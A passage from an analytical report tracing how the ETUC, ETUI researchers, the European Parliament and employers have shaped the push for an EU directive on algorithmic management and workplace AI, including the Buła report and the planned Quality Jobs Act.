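The ETUC also does not explain what should happen in a warehouse with neither a union nor a works council. Read literally, its rule would ban monitoring there, which many governments would probably not accept. If the directive did not require an agreement in these workplaces, the workers with the least bargaining power would have the weakest protection.

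### Where the resolution came from

Ponce Del Castillo is the only researcher whom the ETUC cites more than once in the resolution's twelve footnotes. The third footnote names her 2018 and 2020 briefs as "scientific work and evidence" on which the ETUC says it based its resolution of July 2020. The footnote does not support the call for a directive, but it belatedly confirms her influence on the July 2020 resolution, which the wording shared with her 2020 brief had already suggested.

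The last footnote, on the AI literacy passage, cites her 2022 article. The ETUC copied three consecutive statements from it almost exactly, including the remark that technical skill alone "mostly serves the interests of one's employer". It credited her but did not use quotation marks. It also added practical demands to her definition, such as a right for workers' representatives to be trained at the employer's expense.

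None of the footnotes cites her 2021 brief, the ETUI publication that had asked for a directive. But the drafters copied words from the 2022 article, which discusses separate rules for the workplace a few paragraphs later. The ETUC may well have taken the idea from there or from conversations with the article's author, but the resolution does not credit anyone with it.

For the impact assessment, the ETUC cites Adams-Prassl and colleagues' blueprint for regulating algorithmic management, which they circulated in 2021 as an informal discussion document, or "non-paper". Ponce Del Castillo had also wanted employers to assess risks with workers' representatives before using AI, but in her 2022 article she proposed adding this duty to the AI Act. The blueprint is therefore the more direct source for this demand.

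The DGB's position paper influenced the ETUC's call for a directive, although the ETUC does not cite it. The DGB had wanted to classify AI as high-risk if it affects employees "in the employment relationship or in matters of training or further education". The ETUC uses the same unusual phrase, in quotation marks but without a source, to define the scope of its proposed directive. Both organisations use the expression "good work by design" and want collective agreements because they think individual consent is not enough. The DGB had also argued that labour law provisions needed a legal basis other than Article 114. Ponce Del Castillo had made a similar point in her 2022 article, but more briefly and without naming Article 114.

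The backgrounds of the staff who prepared the text help explain this mixture. The draft that the ETUC (2022) put before its Executive Committee lists Isabelle Schömann as the responsible officer and Stefan Gran as the adviser. Schömann was a former ETUI researcher, while Gran had headed the DGB's Brussels office, according to the OECD's *Stefan Gran*. It is not clear which of them wrote which passages, but the resolution's legal argument and scope closely follow the DGB's, while it calls for a type of law that ETUI had proposed and the DGB had not.

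The Executive Committee's version differs from the draft in only a few places. It adds a demand for third-party assessment of high-risk systems, a way for workers to correct decisions made by an algorithm, and references to Articles 22 and 88 of the GDPR, on automated decisions and employment data. The DGB and UNI Europa had both asked for independent assessment in 2021, so affiliates may have requested at least that addition. The Executive Committee's version also keeps the draft's passage from Ponce Del Castillo's article.

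On surveillance, the institute seems to have moved towards the ETUC's position. In 2020 only the ETUC had demanded a ban on intrusive technologies. By the 2021 webinar Ponce Del Castillo was also calling for one, and she did so again in the 2022 article. Her work may have helped the ETUC justify the ban in its 2022 resolution.

### The position of March 2025

The ETUC repeated its call in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers, Not Just for Profit*, which its Executive Committee adopted in March 2025. By then the Platform Work Directive was law, and the ETUC described the directive's chapter on algorithmic management as a strong foundation for rules covering every workplace. The demand had become easier to explain because the EU had already accepted many of the principles for platform workers.

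Most of the position concerns other subjects. The ETUC condemned the Commission's plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, which it said would make it hard for workers to get redress for accidents, unfair dismissals or biased hiring. It wanted companies to answer for conditions in their supply chains, where people label data and moderate disturbing content for low pay. It also asked for consent and payment when AI developers use creative work, mandatory reporting on AI's environmental effects, and stricter competition law against the largest technology companies. Some of its supporting claims are weak. For example, it gives no source for its claim that training large models can use as much electricity as entire countries.

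Little of this new material can be traced to ETUI. In 2021, UNI Europa had already written about the low pay and stress of "ghost workers" who label data. According to Holtgrewe and colleagues, industriAll Europe had warned in 2019 that companies could build monopolies on data from machines at work. The only researcher the ETUC names in the position is the economist Daron Acemoglu. The position's appeal to the precautionary principle and its demand for AI literacy echo Ponce Del Castillo's work, but by 2025 the ETUC had used both for years.

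The position also draws on a paper that the ETUC discussed internally in December 2024. In its summary of the paper, the ETUC lists job losses, discrimination, surveillance, ethics, training and innovation led by workers as the main challenges, but names no author or institute. ETUI or any of the ETUC's affiliates may have contributed to it.

### Support beyond the ETUC

IndustriAll Europe soon adopted the demand. After Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act in June 2023, industriAll Europe called for a "dedicated instrument" for AI at work. Once negotiators had agreed on the Act, it asked for a directive with minimum standards, outside experts, impact assessments and a ban on intrusive monitoring. These demands closely follow the key messages of the ETUC's resolution. This support is politically useful, but it is not independent confirmation, because industriAll Europe belongs to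 the ETUC. IndustriAll Europe's later AI strategy relied on OECD findings and a study of industrial sectors by the consultancy Syndex, which suggests that the demand no longer depended on ETUI's research. In October 2025 the ETUC told MEPs in *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* (2025) that its affiliates unanimously supported a directive.

The European Confederation of Independent Trade Unions (CESI) is a better test because it is separate from the ETUC. CESI's working group on the future of work demanded an "EU AI at work act" to complement the AI Act in *Shaping the AI-driven workplace* (2024). The paper cited neither ETUI nor the ETUC, and its own proposals included a levy on companies that profit from AI to support workers who lose their jobs. CESI later asked specifically for a directive that would extend the safeguards for platform workers to all workers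 and put Article 88 of the GDPR into practice in the workplace.

CESI's agreement is weaker evidence because its working group wrote three years after ETUI's brief and almost two years after the ETUC's resolution, when the idea was already familiar in Brussels. The 2021 criticisms of the AI Act are stronger evidence. The labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano objected to self-assessment for AI at work in *The EU proposed regulation on AI* (Global Workplace Law and Policy, 2021), before ETUI's brief appeared. The DGB and UNI Europa made the same objection, and Adams-Prassl and his colleagues were drafting rules for algorithmic management. They all saw without ETUI's help that the Act left workers poorly protected.

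They had not yet turned that criticism into a union demand for a separate directive, and ETUI was early in calling for one. Holtgrewe and colleagues associate the argument for a stand-alone directive with Ponce Del Castillo, though they do not say that she persuaded the ETUC. The unions would probably have made the same demand without her. The Commission's December 2021 proposal for rules on algorithmic management on platforms gave them an obvious precedent, and the ETUC, industriAll Europe and CESI all later asked why other workers should have less protection. Without ETUI, the ETUC might have made the demand later, or kept hoping for amendments for longer.

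## The European Parliament's initiative and the Quality Jobs Act

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU lets it ask the Commission to do so. In 2025 it used this power to ask for rules on algorithmic management. The Committee on Employment and Social Affairs published a draft report on 26 June that recommended a directive, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*. Andrzej Buła, a Polish MEP from the centre-right European People's Party, led the work. Three months earlier, a Commission study had found that existing EU laws addressed only some of the risks to workers.

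Buła's draft met little resistance. Every political group supported EU rules when the committee debated it on 15 July, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. The committee adopted the report on 11 November by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. Almost a quarter of the MEPs who took part abstained, so the low number of votes against does not necessarily mean strong support.

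The final recommendations are narrower than the draft in one respect, because they apply only to workers and their employers and no longer cover solo self-employed people. MEPs also replaced the draft's definition of algorithmic management with the one in the Platform Work Directive, as the Swiss data law website datenrecht.ch notes. That definition covers electronic systems, with or without AI, that monitor or evaluate people or that make or support decisions with a significant effect on working conditions.

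### What Parliament recommended

The European Parliament attached eleven recommendations to its resolution. Employers would have to tell workers and their representatives in writing which systems they use or plan to use, what data these process and how the systems affect working conditions. Workers could ask for an explanation of decisions about matters such as their tasks, schedule, pay or performance rating, and for a review if they thought a decision infringed their rights. If the review found an infringement, the employer would have to correct it, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system, and compensate the worker. Labour inspectors would monitor how the systems affect health and fundamental rights.

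Much of this matches what the ETUC demanded in 2022, but workers would have less say over whether an employer may use a system at all.

| Subject | ETUC, 2022 | Parliament, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All workplaces, with or without AI | The same |
| Data on emotions, private conversations and time off | Ban | Ban, including during recruitment |
| Monitoring | Only with a collective agreement | Information and consultation |
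| Decisions reserved for humans | All that affect the employment relationship | Hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay changes and discipline |
| Assessment before use | Working conditions, fundamental rights and equality | Mainly health and safety |
| Outside experts | At the employer's expense | A topic for consultation |
| Stronger national rules | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The most important difference concerns collective agreement. MEPs want employers to consult workers' representatives on significant new systems under the EU's 2002 directive on information and consultation. For such decisions, the directive requires employers to seek an agreement but not to reach one. It also exempts small firms, applying only to companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, depending on the country. In the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the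 use of algorithmic management*, Buła presented employers' freedom as an advantage of his report, promising them "the full right to choose the systems they use".

Parliament may have made the weaker demand for a legal reason. It chose the part of Article 153 that covers working conditions, where governments can decide by qualified majority. A right for unions to block a system would come close to co-determination, which requires unanimity. A proposal that any one government could veto would have had little chance of passing, though MEPs did not give this as their reason.

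Parliament also left out the demand for employer-funded experts, mentioning "the assistance of experts" only as one of the support measures that employers should discuss with workers' representatives. The Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring platforms with more than 250 workers in a country to pay for an expert if the cost is proportionate. Parliament wants the new law to protect workers at least as well as that directive does, which gives unions an argument for restoring the demand. Tea Jarc, an ETUC officer, told Euronews (2025) that many unions lack the expertise or capacity to deal with algorithmic management. Without expert help, their representatives could be consulted and still be unable to question how a system calculates its scores.

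Parliament also leaves out the ETUC's older demand to shift the burden of proof to employers, asking only that workers have access to evidence in legal proceedings. On biometric data, however, MEPs were stricter than the ETUC. In 2020 the ETUC would have allowed exceptions by law or collective agreement, but Parliament's list has none. Read literally, the list would prevent a factory from using fingerprint readers on its doors, which MEPs probably did not intend.

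At the warehouse whose software times workers and recommends dismissal after three warnings, Parliament's recommendations would still require the employer to examine the risks of injury and stress together with workers' representatives. A manager would have to decide on each warning and on the dismissal. But the employer could keep ranking workers by speed even if the union objected.

### The evidence for ETUI's part

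There is no direct evidence that ETUI contributed to the Buła report. In their resolution, MEPs cite the Commission's study, an OECD survey of employers, Eurobarometer polls and a World Economic Forum forecast, but no work by ETUI or the ETUC. The closest they come is a reference to the 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, which the ETUC signed with the European employers' organisations.

To support the committee's work, the European Parliament's research service commissioned a study from researchers at the Italian Fondazione Giacomo Brodolini, the consultancy Milieu and the university KU Leuven. None of its authors worked for ETUI. Published in October 2025, the study compared a non-binding recommendation, amendments to several existing directives and a new law on algorithmic management. It favoured the new law because this would give companies the most legal certainty without affecting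 firms that do not use algorithmic management. ETUI had called for a separate directive in 2021, but on different grounds. The study cannot have prompted Buła's proposal, since he had already recommended a directive in June.

The wording of Parliament's list of prohibited practices suggests another source, the Platform Work Directive. The list follows the directive closely, even repeating its phrase on predicting "the exercise of fundamental rights, including the freedom of association". The bans the ETUC called for in 2022 resemble the Commission's 2021 proposal for the same directive. The ETUC and Parliament could therefore have arrived at similar bans without either copying the other or ETUI.

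Two of ETUI's favourite themes appear in the resolution in a different form. MEPs invoke the precautionary principle together with "ethics-by-default", although Ponce Del Castillo had urged lawmakers not to rely on ethics. They also treat AI literacy mainly as a matter of training and skills, whereas she emphasised critical understanding. If MEPs took these themes from her work, they dropped what was distinctive about them.

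Her clearest link with Parliament is the July 2021 webinar, where she described her proposed directive at the invitation of Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP. At least one MEP therefore knew of the idea four years before Buła's draft. ETUI researchers may also have spoken at later hearings or met MEPs privately, and the study may have drawn on the institute's publications, but such influence is unproven.

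On 13 October 2025, Isabelle Schömann wrote to MEPs on behalf of the ETUC, asking them to support the directive "as proposed" in Buła's report. She wanted human oversight, paid training in AI and a central role for collective bargaining on data collection and surveillance. She also raised subjects that Buła's report hardly covered, such as poor conditions for data labellers outside Europe and the Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. She did not mention the ETUI or any research.

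Schömann wrote her short letter almost four months after the draft appeared, so it cannot be the reason Buła called for a directive, though it may have helped keep the majority together before the committee vote. She did not insist that employers obtain an agreement before monitoring workers, or ask for employer-funded experts. MEPs who read only this letter would not have known that the ETUC considered both demands essential.

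### The Quality Jobs Act

The Commission replied to Parliament on 10 March 2026. It repeated its general commitment to answer such requests with legislation, but made this depend on the outcome of its talks with the social partners. Agence Europe called the Commission's intentions vague.

By then the Commission had already begun work on the Quality Jobs Act, a planned law on working conditions that could cover algorithmic management. President Ursula von der Leyen had announced it in September 2025. Agence Europe's *AI at work, health, subcontracting* reported that on 4 December the Commission asked the social partners whether the EU should act on algorithmic management, among other subjects. Parliament's final vote, almost two weeks later, added political pressure, but algorithmic management was already on the Commission's agenda.

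Twelve union organisations and 22 employers' organisations answered this first consultation. The ETUC (2026) adopted its reply at an extraordinary meeting of its Executive Committee on 28 January and again called for binding law. The second consultation, on the possible content of the Act, ran from 20 July to 28 September. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists the aims for algorithmic management as more transparent and "human-centred" decisions and protection from "excessive monitoring". Parliament's recommendations would fit these aims, but much weaker rules could too, depending largely on what counts as excessive.

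The other subjects were health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. By late August, the Commission had not decided whether to propose one directive or several, according to *The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026). A single directive would help unions by making it harder for governments to drop the chapter on algorithms, but it would also encourage governments to trade one chapter against another.

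In Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared that the political climate would weaken the rules. Some unions put other issues ahead of algorithms. When 800 workers rallied outside the Commission on 1 December, their main demands were limits on subcontracting, regulation of labour intermediaries and stronger inspections, according to the building workers' federation EFBWW.

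Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president in charge of the Act, had hoped to adopt it in early December 2026, but as of 7 December the Commission had not published it. On that day Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) reported that unions wanted the Commission to rework the Act and that publication was expected on 15 December. There is no official proposal yet to compare with the demands of Parliament or the ETUC.

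Any new rights are also years away. The Platform Work Directive took five years to get from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, rules proposed this month would bind employers from the end of 2031.

### The employers' objections

Employers argue that the EU already regulates AI at work and does not need another law. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, made this argument in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), in which it asked MEPs to reject Buła's report.

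The argument has substance. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, and the AI Act treats many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. Health and safety law obliges employers to protect workers from psychosocial risks, whether a manager or a program sets the pace of work. Discrimination on grounds such as sex or age is illegal even if an algorithm causes it. Employers' main duties under the AI Act start only in December 2027, so nobody can yet know how well they work. MEPs accepted part of this reasoning and asked the Commission to avoid overlapping laws and to test the effects of any proposal on competitiveness and small firms.

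Employers have also found considerable support in the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions and consists of employers, workers and other civil society groups. A counter-opinion from its employer members failed by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. Employers hold only about a third of the seats, so some members outside their group probably voted for it. The EESC (2026) has nevertheless continued to take the workers' side on the main question. In March 2026 it adopted an opinion on how AI and algorithmic management could strengthen workers' rights and improve jobs. Parliament listed an earlier EESC opinion, on "pro-worker" AI, among the documents behind its resolution. Because trade unionists sit on the committee, it gave unions another route to MEPs.

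In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) give the best reply to the employers. They point out that each of the three main laws leaves a gap. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act covers only software that counts as AI. The GDPR protects personal data, but an employer can process data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts.

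Parliament's study also identifies gaps in labour law itself. Employers' general duty to consult does not expressly cover the introduction of algorithmic management. Health and safety law contains no specific duties on surveillance or on software that sets the pace of work. Data protection, market surveillance, labour and safety authorities share enforcement but rarely coordinate. A worker exhausted by their schedule may therefore have to work out which authority is responsible before complaining.

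The lawyers have the better case on coverage. Bitkom and other employers can show that existing law applies to workplace AI, but they can't show that it gives a warehouse worker the rights that a platform courier has. It is less clear whether the gaps do enough harm to justify the cost of filling them. Estimates of how common algorithmic management is differ widely, partly because the surveys ask different questions. One European survey found it in 14.5% of firms, another found that it affects 42.3% of workers, and Eurobarometer put the figure at 51.3%. An OECD survey with broader definitions produced still higher shares. Parliament's study projects that the 42.3% will rise to 55.5% in the medium term and that, without new rules, this will slightly increase stress and measurably worsen work-life balance, autonomy and rest periods. These averages can conceal serious harm in call centres or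 warehouses and very little elsewhere, so there is a case for a law that concentrates on the most intrusive uses. Employers' concern about the burden on small firms is also more persuasive where the software does little more than fill in a rota.

Aloisi and De Stefano also want collective bargaining to cover the design and introduction of these systems, because workers who hear of a system shortly before it is installed can no longer influence it. This is a fair criticism of Parliament's recommendations, which set no minimum period between informing workers and making the change. As evidence for participation, they cite an OECD experiment in which consulting workers improved job quality without reducing productivity gains. The experiment covered only three German firms and tested consultation, not a duty to reach agreement, so it is better evidence for what Parliament asked for than for the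 veto the ETUC wanted.
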